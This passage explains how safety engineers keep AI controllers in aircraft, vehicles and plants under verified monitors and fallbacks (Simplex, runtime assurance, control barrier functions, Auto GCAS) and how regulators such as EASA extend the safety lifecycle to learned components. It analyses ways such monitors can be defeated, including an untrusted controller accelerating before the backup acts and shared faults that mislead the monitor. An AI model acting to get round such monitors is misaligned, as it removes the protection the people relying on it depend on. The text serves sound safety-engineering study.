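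The trips are unlikely to be fully independent. They may share a design, a maintenance crew or a corrosive atmosphere. Engineers usually represent such common-cause failures by a fraction β, the share of one channel's failures that also disable the other. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, give the resulting formula:

PFD ≈ [(1 − β)λT]² ÷ 3 + βλT ÷ 2

The first term covers separate failures of both trips and the second covers shared causes.

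| Shared failures (β) | Both trips fail separately | Shared cause | Total PFD | SIL band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 4 |
| 5% | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 |
| 12% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 |
| 20% | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 |

With a β of 5%, the PFD is nine times higher than with full independence, and shared causes account for about 90% of it. A third identical trip would barely lower the PFD, because this model assumes that a shared cause disables every channel. That assumption is often too pessimistic for larger groups, where a shared cause may leave some channels working.

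The result therefore depends heavily on β, which is hard to estimate. IEC 61508 has a checklist of 37 questions that gives values between 1% and 10% for sensors and valves. Rausand and Lundteigen report criticism that many of the questions are ambiguous and the scores seem arbitrary. The oil and gas industry had long relied on expert judgement and figures from nuclear plants.

Hauge and colleagues went through some 12,000 maintenance reports to replace those figures with field data. They suggested values of 11% to 20% for the main types of equipment, compared with 5% to 7% in the industry's 2013 data handbook. Among shutdown valves, 12 shared causes accounted for 68 of 279 dangerous hidden failures. In one case, poorly designed hydraulic connections made 19 valves close too slowly. In another, 11 valves that open on loss of power had been installed where valves that close on loss of power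 were needed.

These values are rough. For shutdown valves, three ways of calculating β from the same data gave 10%, 16% and 24%, and estimates for individual installations ranged from 5% to 40%. But all three methods gave at least 10% for every type of equipment, so the older figures were too low for these six installations taken together. SINTEF, the Norwegian research institute behind the field study, has since updated the values in its *PDS data handbook* (2021), using much more operating experience.

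Engineers can reduce shared failures by placing channels apart, giving them separate power supplies or using different types of equipment. But technicians who maintain two kinds of valve have more opportunities to make mistakes. The draft third edition of IEC 61508's hardware requirements adds rules for analysing common-cause failures (IEC, 2025). However, IEC's β method covers only hardware, so the PFDs in the table leave out faults in any software that both trips share.

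### False trips and voting

A trip can also occur when nothing is wrong. IEC 61508 classes the faults that cause such trips as safe failures because they normally put the plant in its safe state. But an unnecessary shutdown interrupts production and stresses equipment, and restarting brings further hazards. Sometimes the false action is itself dangerous. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* gives the examples of an airbag that inflates while someone is driving and a valve that wrongly closes the outlet of an oil and gas separator.

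Ye (2020) warns in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* that frequent false trips can also lead operators to distrust the trip and bypass it. A design with an excellent calculated PFD may then give no protection. The process industry's standard, IEC 61511, requires companies to specify a maximum false trip rate for each safety function, but Ye finds that safety engineers often ignore this requirement.

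Fail-safe design increases the number of false trips. If loss of power closes the feed valve, every power fault stops production. Adding a second sensor also increases false trips if either sensor can trip the plant, because either can give a false alarm. Requiring both sensors to agree prevents most false trips, but then a single dead sensor disables the protection.

Engineers call these arrangements one-out-of-two and two-out-of-two voting. Two-out-of-three voting, which trips the plant when any two of three sensors report high pressure, avoids the main weakness of each. The table compares all three arrangements, using the same hidden fault rate, yearly tests and 5% share of common-cause failures as for the trips above. The other assumptions are that each sensor gives 5 × 10⁻⁶ false alarms per hour, that 5% of false alarms have a shared cause, and that repairs take 24 hours.

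| Voting | PFD of the sensors | False trips per year in a plant with 100 such groups |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.0044 | 4.4 |
| One out of two | 0.00024 | 8.8 |
| Two out of two | 0.0088 | 0.22 |
| Two out of three | 0.00029 | 0.22 |

Two-out-of-three voting protects almost as well as one-out-of-two and causes about one-fortieth as many false trips. It still works with one dead sensor, and a false alarm from one sensor does not stop the plant. Most of the remaining failures to trip and false trips come from causes the sensors share. The false trip figures use Ye's formulas. Another method in Lundteigen and Rausand's comparison would double the contribution of shared causes for two-out-of-three, but the false trip rate would still be far below that of a single sensor.

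Voting is less practical for valves, since closing any one valve in a pipe stops the flow. An example system in Ye's paper therefore has three pressure sensors with two-out-of-three voting, one logic unit, and two shutdown valves in series.

### Safe states in plants, aircraft and medical devices

All these mechanisms depend on the designers having defined a safe state. In most process plants that state is a shutdown. Fail-safe valves like the reactor's feed valve bring it about when they lose power, so the trip needs no power to work.

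An aircraft in flight needs fail-operational controls, which keep working after a fault. The Airbus A320 has seven flight control computers. Its elevator and aileron computers each have one channel that calculates a command and another that checks it. If their results differ by too much, the computer disconnects and another takes over. A different type of computer, with different processors and separately written software, can also control the aircraft, which reduces the chance that one design fault disables all the computers.

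Airbus also provides simpler ways to fly the aircraft when faults accumulate. In *normal law*, the pilot's sidestick commands a manoeuvre, and the computers limit it to prevent a stall and excessive bank or speed. In *alternate law*, some of these protections are lost or reduced. In *direct law*, the control surfaces move in proportion to the stick, without these protections. The simpler laws depend on fewer measurements, so they remain usable after a sensor failure that rules out normal law.

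The aircraft remains controllable, but the pilots have to do the work of the lost protections just when something has gone wrong. Redundant sensors do not always prevent this, since ice can block several airspeed probes at once. Runtime assurance, one proposal for using AI safely, follows the same pattern of a complex controller, a monitor and a simpler fallback. Automated cars can also stop, though not every place on a road is safe to stop.

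In medicine, the safe state depends on the therapy. An automated insulin system measures glucose under the skin and adjusts a pump every few minutes. If the system loses the sensor signal, it can return to a background rate that the patient and doctor set in advance. Stopping the pump would be dangerous within hours for someone with type 1 diabetes, while continuing with a high dose could cause a severe fall in blood glucose. The preset rate is a compromise and may be too high, for example after exercise. Insulin already under the skin continues to act for hours, much as reagent in a vessel keeps reacting after its feed valve closes.

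IEC 60601-1-10, the standard for medical controllers that adjust treatment using measurements from the patient, calls the safe state a fallback mode. For a ventilator, the fallback has to keep the patient breathing. If a sensor fails, the ventilator may continue with preset breaths and sound an alarm, and if mains power fails, a battery takes over. If the ventilator itself stops, someone must hear the alarm, reach the bed and start ventilating the patient with a hand-squeezed bag before lack of oxygen causes injury, which can happen within a few minutes. In a hospital a nurse would do this, but at home it may have to be a relative.

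## The view that AI should stay outside the safety function

An insulin pump can fall back to its preset rate however badly its dosing algorithm has gone wrong, because the preset rate does not depend on the algorithm. Many engineers want to treat AI the same way. They would let an AI system fly an aircraft or run a plant, as long as a simpler mechanism, verified by established methods, can always take over and keep the aircraft or plant safe. Nobody then has to prove that the AI behaves well, because it is outside the safety function.

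This avoids most of the difficulty of verifying learned components, because engineers need to verify only the simpler mechanism. As Hobbs, Mote and colleagues point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), that work gets no harder when the AI becomes more complex, and engineers do not have to repeat it when the AI changes. The reactor's owner could retrain the feed-rate network every week without changing or re-verifying the pressure trip.

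### From Simplex to government guidance

The computer scientist Lui Sha gave the idea its best-known form, the *Simplex architecture*, in a 2001 article. Simplex pairs a complex, high-performance controller that may contain errors with a simple one that engineers have verified, and a switch chooses between them. In a doctoral thesis under Sha, Crenshaw (2008) describes the result as a system with the safety of the simple part and the features of the complex one. One of Sha's examples was the Boeing 777, which has a simpler controller as a backup for its sophisticated flight control software. The complex part was conventional software then, but the argument does not depend on how it was produced, so it applies equally to a neural network.

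Simplex belongs to a family of designs that aerospace researchers call *runtime assurance*. ASTM International's standard practice F3269 covers their use in bounding the behaviour of aircraft systems that contain complex functions. Philip Koopman, who works on the safety of automated vehicles, advocates a related design called *doer/checker*. The doer drives, and the checker blocks unsafe outputs. Engineers develop the checker to a stricter standard than the doer. A basic checker only shuts the doer down, so a moving car needs another component to bring it to a stop.

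Governments take a similar view of AI in industrial control. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies in seven countries wrote voluntary guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). They conclude that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because it may be unreliable and can fabricate plausible but false information. They advise operators to set thresholds at which a plant reverts to non-AI systems, keep conventional automation or manual control available, and limit active control by AI without a human in the loop.

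The agencies are less strict about smaller predictive models. They list "maintaining a known safe state" as one use for such models in local controllers. They also expect that some safety thresholds can move from fixed limits to anomaly detection as operators gain experience. Both would bring a learned component close to the safety function, or even inside it.

IEC 61508-3 (2010), the software part of the standard, classes AI for fault correction as "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above, and engineers who use it anyway have to justify the choice. This advice applies only to software that corrects faults within a safety system, and it predates the rise of modern deep learning. It does not stop a company from using AI as the ordinary controller. ISO/IEC include that arrangement, with non-AI safety functions guarding AI-controlled equipment, in the scope of their 2024 report.

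### The last moment to switch

In a runtime assurance system, an untrusted controller, such as a neural network or a human pilot, proposes an action. A monitor applies a switching rule to the proposed action and the system's current state. If the rule permits the action, the system carries it out unchanged. Otherwise a verified backup controller takes over, for example by applying the brakes.

A switching rule that waits until the system breaks a safety limit acts too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but it cannot stop in time. The rule therefore has to switch while the backup can still keep the system within the limit.

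Suppose an AI drives a vehicle at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The backup brakes at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds. The vehicle covers 15 × 0.2 = 3 metres before the brakes act and 15² ÷ (2 × 6) = 18.75 metres while braking, so it needs 21.75 metres to stop. If the monitor checks the gap every 0.1 seconds, the vehicle can cover another 1.5 metres between checks. The backup must therefore take over at the first check where the gap is 23.25 metres or less. With a threshold of 21.75 metres, the gap could be 21.8 metres at one check and 20.3 metres at the next, which is too short to stop in.

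This calculation assumes that the AI holds the vehicle's speed constant until the brakes act, but an untrusted controller might accelerate instead. If it accelerates at 3 m/s² for those 0.3 seconds, the vehicle reaches 15.9 m/s, and the threshold has to be 25.7 metres.

An error in the assumed braking rate has a larger effect. On a wet road that allows braking at only 4 m/s², a vehicle that switches at 23.25 metres could hit the obstacle at 8.7 m/s (31 km/h). Hobbs and colleagues warn that a safety guarantee derived from a model is invalid if the real system differs significantly from the model. The designers could assume a wet road at all times and set the threshold at 32.6 metres, but the vehicle would then brake unnecessarily early on dry roads.

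For a single car approaching a wall, an engineer can work out every safe combination of speed and distance in advance. This is often impractical for more complicated systems, so an onboard computer can instead repeatedly simulate what the backup would do from the current state and check that the system would end up somewhere it can safely remain. For a car, that could be a standstill in a safe place. For an aeroplane, which cannot stop in the air, it could be a circling pattern. The further ahead the computer has to simulate, the more sensitive its prediction is to measurement errors.

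Designers also decide when the untrusted controller gets control back. Some systems return control as soon as the state is safe again. Others keep the backup in control until the system meets a set release condition, which prevents rapid switching.

### Control barrier functions

Full braking at the last moment is safe but abrupt. A *control barrier function* allows the monitor to correct the AI more gradually. It is a function h of the system's state that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The monitor permits an action only if h does not fall too fast:

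dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here α is a positive constant that the designers choose. When h is large, it may fall quickly, but the permitted rate of decrease shrinks to zero as h approaches zero, so h never becomes negative.

Ignoring delays, h for the vehicle is the gap d minus the braking distance, so h = d − v² ÷ 12, where v is the speed. The condition becomes u ≤ 6 × (αh ÷ v − 1), where u is the acceleration. The table gives the results at 15 m/s with α = 0.5 per second.

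| Gap (metres) | h (metres) | What the monitor permits |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 41.25 | Accelerating at up to 2.25 m/s² |
| 48.75 | 30 | Holding the speed or braking |
| 40 | 21.25 | Braking at 1.75 m/s² or harder |
| 18.75 | 0 | Full braking at 6 m/s² |

The monitor normally picks the permitted action closest to the one the AI proposed. The vehicle starts to slow gently well before it would need an emergency stop. A larger α would give the AI more freedom at a distance and make the final braking sharper.

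The same condition can be used for an aircraft, a robot arm or a reactor if someone can find a suitable h. Finding one is difficult for systems with many interacting variables. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the usual methods scale poorly and may produce a safe region much smaller than the true one. If so, the monitor overrides the AI in many situations that are not dangerous.

### Aircraft, data centres and a distillation column

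The US Air Force has used runtime assurance on fighter aircraft since 2014, with a human pilot as the untrusted controller. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) uses GPS, a digital terrain map and aircraft performance data to predict whether the aircraft will hit the ground. If so, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g at the last instant. The pilot can override it.

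In May 2016, a student F-16 pilot passed out over Arizona during a turn at nearly 9 g. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while an instructor in another aircraft shouted at the student to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the jet out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Lockheed Martin, one of the developers, gives the highest published count on its undated page *Auto GCAS*, which credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) had counted 11 pilots and 10 aircraft after a rescue in July 2020. These counts depend partly on judgement about what would have happened without the system. The Mobility Forum's *Software Saves Lives* (2022) describes three activations on F-22s, of which Lockheed Martin considered one a definite save, while the Air Force Safety Center counted all three.

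A count of rescues also gives no failure rate, because it leaves out any crashes that the system failed to prevent. According to AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the system can prevent 98% of ground collisions. The armed forces evidently trust it. According to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*, it was on all active F-22s, nearly all of the Air Force's F-35As and about two-thirds of its F-16s. Aviation Week reported in *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* (2026) that the US Navy is preparing to install it on Super Hornets and Growlers.

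Auto GCAS is good evidence that a monitor can protect a system from a controller that nobody can verify. But its conditions are favourable: the terrain is mapped and doesn't move, and pulling up is nearly always the right response. Avoiding other aircraft is harder because the system must also locate them. AFRL developed an extended version that does this and flight-tested it in 2017. Several years later it was still not in service because it lacked a fast, encrypted data link between aircraft.

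Two industrial projects used AI as the controller. In 2018, Google DeepMind reported that a learned system was directly controlling the cooling in several Google data centres. Every five minutes, neural networks predicted how different settings would affect energy use and selected those expected to use the least energy within safety limits. The local control system checked the settings before applying them and could revert to conventional rules. The company reported average energy savings of about 30%.

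In 2022, an AI controller from the Japanese company Yokogawa ran a distillation column for 35 days at a chemical plant that now belongs to ENEOS Materials. Operators had previously adjusted the column's valves by hand. ENEOS Materials adopted the controller for regular use in 2023.

Both projects are evidence that AI can run real equipment productively alongside conventional controls. They are weaker evidence about safety, because neither the energy savings nor 35 days of steady operation shows how well the fallback would work after a serious AI error.

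### The AI's own error rate

A reliable backup limits the harm from each AI error, but the total risk also depends on how often the AI makes errors. The reactor's trip met its target of 0.001 bursts a year partly because it had to act only once every two years. Suppose a new AI controller pushes the pressure to the trip limit once a month. Even if the trip keeps the same hidden fault rate and is tested every four months, the expected number of bursts rises to about 0.007 a year, nearly seven times the target.

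Hobbs and colleagues accept that engineers still need some confidence in the primary controller, and present runtime assurance as an addition to it. The reactor's owner would have to know roughly how often the trip has to override the AI. That is much easier to establish than whether the AI ever makes a dangerous error. If the trip acts once a month, the owner can find that out from a year of records. Retraining the network could change the rate, though, so the owner would have to measure it again after every update.

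### What the monitor can measure

The main objection to keeping AI outside the safety function is that a monitor needs trustworthy measurements. The reactor trip gets them from a pressure sensor, and Auto GCAS gets them from GPS and a map, but an automated car has to detect pedestrians, cyclists and debris, usually with learned components. If the monitor takes its list of obstacles from the AI and the AI misses a pedestrian, the monitor has no gap to compare with the 23.25-metre threshold. Giving the monitor its own neural network would put a learned component inside the safety function, and engineers would have to measure how often it fails.

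Supporters reply that a monitor can often work with much cruder perception than the AI needs. A car has to recognise a cyclist to predict the cyclist's path, but a monitor that only prevents collisions may only need to detect that something solid is ahead. *Perception Simplex*, by Sha and colleagues, applies this approach to automated vehicles. Its monitor uses lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and a conventional algorithm that groups the reflections into objects.

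Engineers can prove that this algorithm will detect any object at distance x whose height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. If k is 0.01 and b is 0.2 metres, the monitor is guaranteed to detect an object 0.5 metres high from 30 metres away. With the braking, delay and checking interval from the earlier example, the vehicle can stop within that distance from about 17 m/s. The monitor is guaranteed to detect an object 0.3 metres high only from 10 metres, which lowers the safe speed to about 9 m/s. The vehicle is therefore guaranteed to stop in time only up to a maximum speed, which depends on the smallest object it must not hit.

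Crude perception also causes unnecessary stops. The monitor in Perception Simplex cannot determine which lane an object is in, and its only response is to stop completely, so it may brake hard for a car parked safely to one side. These stops delay passengers and can lead to rear-end collisions.

### Letting the monitor use learned outputs

In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), including Sha, try to reduce these stops by relaxing the separation between the AI and the monitor. Their monitor still detects obstacles with lidar and the conventional algorithm, but uses the AI's lane detection to judge whether an obstacle is in the vehicle's path. It brakes for an obstacle in the vehicle's own lane, releases the throttle for one in a neighbouring lane, and ignores anything further to the side.

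They derive conditions under which the monitor can use an AI output without losing its original guarantee, which covers failures of the AI's obstacle detection. The output must be independent of obstacle detection, meaning that neither feeds into the other, as is the case for lane detection. They exclude anything that feeds into obstacle detection, such as a preprocessing step, because one fault there could make both the AI and the monitor miss an obstacle. They also exclude outputs that depend on obstacle detection, because these would create a feedback loop that the proof does not cover.

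The guarantee also requires that the sensors work and that obstacles are stationary or moving away, so it does not cover a pedestrian who steps into the road.

Bansal and colleagues tested the design in a driving simulator. To imitate a missed obstacle, they recorded the AI's actions on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. They ran each design ten times in each situation.

| Design | Obstacle in the vehicle's lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle in a neighbouring lane: runs that completed the route |
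|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The new design avoided most of the unnecessary stops and still prevented every collision with an obstacle in the vehicle's lane. The samples are small, but the difference between one completed route and seven is unlikely to be chance. In a separate simulator, the monitor sent the AI the location of the missed obstacle so that the AI could plan a new path before the monitor had to brake. The vehicle completed its route in 29 of 39 runs.

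Bansal and colleagues assumed correct lane detection in all these tests. They argue that this is reasonable because an automated car with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway, much as a car with faulty brakes is. They accept that their design is riskier than Perception Simplex if lane and obstacle detection both fail, but they call the increase in risk marginal.

The paper's own formula allows a much larger increase. Suppose that a lane detection fault by itself leads to a dangerous action with probability 0.2, that a missed obstacle does so with probability 0.9 if no monitor intervenes, and that a lane detection fault keeps the monitor from intervening half the time. When lane detection and obstacle detection both fail, the probability of a dangerous action is 0.2 with Perception Simplex, 0.56 with the new design and 0.92 with no monitor.

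The risk therefore depends on how often both functions fail together. The independence condition prevents one function from feeding into the other, but it allows them to share a cause of failure. In the simulator, a single network produced both outputs from the same camera and lidar data. Glare from a low sun could make both outputs wrong, much as one blocked pipe can distort two pressure readings. The monitor's lidar would still detect an obstacle ahead, but wrong lane data could cause the monitor to place the obstacle in the next lane and release the throttle when it should brake.

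## The view that the safety lifecycle can be extended to AI components

The monitor in Synergistic Simplex can release the throttle at the wrong moment because it relies on learned lane detection. Anyone who puts such a design on the road must show that the lane detection is good enough. Many regulators and standards committees think engineers can do this by extending the existing safety lifecycle to cover data and training.

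Supporters of this view first point to functions that nobody knows how to write as rules, such as finding a runway in a camera image. If regulators kept learned components out of every safety-related role, pilots and drivers would have to do without these functions, and people could die as a result. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) told a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities that some AI reduces existing risks or allows safety improvements that conventional methods could not achieve.

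On this view, most of the lifecycle can stay as it is. Engineers still analyse hazards, set requirements, test the result, monitor it in service and control changes. The difference is in implementation, where programmers used to turn requirements into code. The US Federal Aviation Administration writes in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* that AI systems get their performance from learning, without the engineering principles that guide ordinary design. Data and training now take the place of code, so they need their own requirements, reviews and tests.

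EASA worked this out in detail in a March 2024 concept paper, which gives companies provisional objectives for machine learning in aviation. Its overall target is for AI to bring no more risk than an equivalent conventional system. The paper is not binding, but by 2023 EASA was already applying two earlier versions to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for products with features the ordinary rules do not cover.

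### Authority and criticality

EASA classifies AI by how much authority it has. The agency's 2026 summary adds a Level 0 below the original three.

| Level | Who decides and acts |
|---|---|
| 0 | The AI gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision |
| 1A and 1B | A person decides and acts. The AI supplies information (1A) or helps the person choose an action (1B) |
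| 2A | The AI carries out tasks assigned in advance to help a person reach a goal, and the person can override it |
| 2B | The AI and the person share a goal and can reassign tasks as they go. The person can still override the AI |
| 3A | The AI decides and acts while a person monitors it remotely |
| 3B | The AI decides and acts with no person involved |

In an example of Level 2B, a pilot and an AI system descend an aircraft together. The AI manages the speed with the throttle and airbrakes, and the pilot manages the aircraft's attitude and trim.

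A system's level does not determine how much harm its failure could do. A Level 1 advisory system can be dangerous if the pilot has no time to check the advice. The severity grades that aviation engineers already use, called development assurance levels, therefore still apply. They run from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety.

EASA will at first accept only AI whose parts are at level C or below. For unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in data without labelled answers, the limit is D. Designers can sometimes assign a lower level to a part when an independent part backs it up, but not inside the AI component. The agency attributes these restrictions to its limited operating experience with its own guidance and to the lack of accepted ways to meet some of the objectives for the most critical levels.

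Under these limits, the agency agrees with the engineers who want AI outside the safety function that learned components should be kept out of roles where a single failure could destroy an aircraft. They disagree about less critical roles and about whether the exclusion should be permanent.

### Learning assurance

EASA calls the added work *learning assurance*. It covers all the planned steps that give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The trained component must meet its requirements, perform well on data not used in training (*generalisation*) and keep working under disturbances (*robustness*).

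Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. Requirements run down the left side in increasing detail, the code is at the bottom, and tests run up the right side. Learning assurance adds a second V to make a W. The first V covers the data and the training, and the second covers the version of the model that runs on the aircraft.

A camera system that helps a pilot land by finding the runway, similar to one of the agency's use cases, shows how the steps work. The engineers first describe the conditions in which the whole system must operate, its *operational domain*, which might include daylight, rain and a range of approach angles. They then write a more detailed *operational design domain* (ODD) for the AI component. The ODD adds conditions that affect the network but would seldom appear in an aircraft specification, such as image brightness and blur from vibration. Some limits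 depend on others. For example, the permitted distance from the runway may be shorter in haze.

The ODD is usually narrower than the operational domain. If the aircraft may land in heavier rain than the network can handle, another part of the system has to cover those conditions.

The engineers next write requirements for the data's origin, accuracy, labels and coverage, and then collect images from across the ODD. They may fill gaps with synthetic images. They divide the images into three independent sets: one to train the network, one to compare candidate models during development, and one for the final test. Two frames from the same landing look almost identical, so the test is too easy if one is in the training set and the other is in the test set. EASA may accept some overlap between the sets for less critical uses.

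After training, the engineers test the model against its requirements. They then convert it to run on the aircraft's computer and test it again, because conversion can change its outputs, for instance by rounding its numbers more coarsely.

Development also produces requirements that nobody planned. For example, a team with too few pictures of snow-covered runways might exclude snow from the ODD. The team sees this as a choice about data, but an airline could then encounter snow while using a system that wasn't designed for it. EASA therefore wants every such requirement sent back to the people who assess the safety of the whole system.

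In an early trial of the process, Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, applied it to PyCASX, a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress data. The resulting ODD was more detailed than others for the same use, which is evidence that engineers can follow the method, though a more detailed ODD does not by itself mean fewer failures. PyCASX is also a favourable case because engineers can compare the compressed version with the original, whereas they can only check a runway detector against labels that people or programs have given to images.

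*Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (Christensen, 2025) reports that the W-shaped process at first applied only to supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, with some early ideas for other kinds of learning. But developers had begun to use it outside aviation.

### From test errors to a failure probability

EASA also asks for a failure rate where the safety assessment needs one, and following the process does not produce it. To estimate the rate, engineers list the ways the component can fail, measure how often each failure occurs in tests, and add a margin because performance in service may be worse. They then work out how the rest of the system changes the result.

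Suppose the runway detector gets 10 of 10,000 independent test images badly wrong, an error rate of 0.1%. Hoeffding's inequality, a general statistical bound, adds a margin of about 1.2 percentage points at 95% confidence, so the engineers would have to assume an error rate of up to 1.3%. A method better suited to rare errors gives an upper limit of 0.17% from the same test. If the margin is still too large for the safety requirement, EASA suggests constraining the training further to get a tighter bound, or changing the system's design.

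Even the tighter figure is an average over all the images. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 images were taken facing a low sun, and 6 of the 10 errors were among them. The error rate is then 6% in low sun and 0.04% everywhere else. The agency wants engineers to look for conditions with higher error rates and deal with them, perhaps by forbidding use of the system in low sun.

Conventional software that runs after the network can also catch errors, for example by rejecting a runway position that jumps between frames. But errors in consecutive frames are not independent, because sunlight that spoils one frame is still there in the next. Two wrong frames in a row could be far more common than the roughly one in a million pairs expected if errors were independent. Assuming independence here is the same mistake as assuming that two pressure trips never fail from a shared cause.

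EASA acknowledges in a footnote that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is challenging and needs more work. One reason, as the runway example shows, is that converting an error rate per image into a rate per flight hour requires an assumption about how errors cluster.

### Monitoring the operational design domain

All these figures apply only within the ODD, so EASA expects the system to check that it is still operating within it. The monitoring covers the inputs, the outputs and the AI's confidence in its outputs. Inputs are within the ODD only if each value is in range and the overall mix of values resembles the one the engineers assumed.

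The mix of images can change the average error rate even when a check on individual values would find nothing wrong with any image. In the runway example, 1% of the test images faced a low sun. If an airline moves the system to a route where 20% of landings face a low sun, the average error rate rises from 0.1% to about 1.2%.

Range checks are fairly simple for a few sensor readings such as speed and temperature. Camera images are much harder to check because no short list of limits separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones. For these, EASA suggests an out-of-distribution discriminator, which estimates whether an input resembles the training data. The discriminator may itself be learned, in which case it also needs assurance.

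The response depends on which boundary the aircraft has crossed. If it is outside the ODD but still inside the wider operational domain, other functions must maintain the intended behaviour. If it is outside the operational domain, the system cannot provide that behaviour, so it must alert the crew, who follow a procedure to stay safe. With the runway detector, the procedure could be to break off the approach and climb away.

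The monitoring results go into a record. The airline uses it to check that crews are using the system safely. The manufacturer uses it to look for drift from the original assumptions, much as a plant's engineers compare demands on a pressure trip with their risk analysis. After an accident, investigators need it to reconstruct what the AI received and what it did, so an airborne system needs a memory unit that survives a crash.

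EASA's guidance covers only models that are frozen at approval, so the network does not change in service. The agency told the trade publisher Halldale that it would keep this rule in its first proposed regulations. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, developers would retrain a model offline and introduce the new version through a documented change process. This prevents the component from drifting away from what its developers tested, but a known weakness stays in service until the next approved update.

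### The state of the aviation rules

EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The agency wrote the proposal, which contains general specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the European Union's AI Act. It covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September the agency had not published its responses.

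A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that it was due in 2026, but it had not appeared as of September 2026.

The technical guidance has moved ahead of the regulations. In June 2026 the agency released a draft third issue of its concept paper for comment until 12 August. The draft adds Level 3, where the responsible person may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). It also adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge. Approval may take much longer. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that the agency expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035.

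The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter limits. It told Halldale that humans must remain the sole decision-makers, and warned against rules that could give AI even limited operational authority. It also considers systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or trace how they reach a decision. Taken strictly, that standard would rule out most large neural networks, including a runway detector that only advises the pilot.

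EASA, by contrast, wants developers to open the "black box" of opaque systems as far as practicable, but accepts that they may not fully succeed. In that case, they have to reduce the remaining risk by other means, such as limiting how the AI is used or changing the surrounding system. Learning assurance therefore still relies on protective design, just as runtime assurance still needs a reasonably good primary controller.

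### Industrial equipment and road vehicles

In industrial safety, ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) covers three uses of AI. A learned component can carry out part of a safety function. For example, a network could decide when to close the reactor's feed valve. A learned component can also control equipment that conventional safety functions protect. Finally, engineers can use AI to help design a safety function, for instance to write the trip's software.

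A tool can introduce a fault into a safety function even if it never runs in the plant. Aviation faces the same problem, and EASA addresses it by considering how the tool's output is used. A tool may need no approval of its own if someone independently checks all of its output, but if people rely on the output without that check, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk.

TR 5469 also sorts AI technology into three classes by how well engineers can verify it. Class I technology, which might include a small model of the reactor's heat balance, fits existing functional safety standards. Class II technology does not fully fit them, but engineers can identify other methods that achieve the required properties. For Class III, no adequate set of methods is known. The class depends on what engineers know as well as on the network, so a better verification method could move a technology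 from Class III to Class II.

Because a technical report can only inform, ISO and IEC are developing a technical specification, TS 22440, that can contain requirements. The draft third edition of IEC 61508 treats AI as one class of software technology and relies on TS 22440 for the details. This keeps fast-changing material out of a standard that takes well over a decade to revise, but a manufacturer cannot learn from IEC 61508 alone what an AI safety function needs. The draft's general and software parts word the scope for AI differently, so the exact scope depends on the final text.

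Carmakers have their own specification, ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, which builds on two older standards. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken camera. ISO 21448 covers systems that have no fault but are inadequate for the situation, such as a working camera blinded by low sun. Most errors of learned components resemble the second kind. Under ISO/PAS 8800, engineers derive the AI's requirements from the vehicle's safety requirements, manage the data through its own lifecycle, and keep checking their assumptions after the car is on sale.

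Researchers at the University of York developed AMLAS, a method that turns similar work into a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It has six stages: defining the scope, setting safety requirements for the learned component, managing data, training, verification and deployment. At each stage the engineers record a claim and the evidence for it. For a pedestrian detector, they might claim that the test data include enough people in wheelchairs, and support this with a count and an explanation of why that number is enough. A reviewer can then challenge a particular claim, which is much harder with a folder of test reports.

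### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act brings the same lifecycle into general law. Its main safety duties fall on providers of high-risk AI systems, and four of its articles closely match the practices of safety engineers.

| Article | What the provider has to do |
|---|---|
| 9 | Run a continuous risk management process over the system's whole life, and reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level |
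| 14 | Design the system so that people can oversee it and, where appropriate, stop it in a safe state |
| 15 | Achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Backup or fail-safe plans are one way to provide robustness |
| 72 | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance after release |

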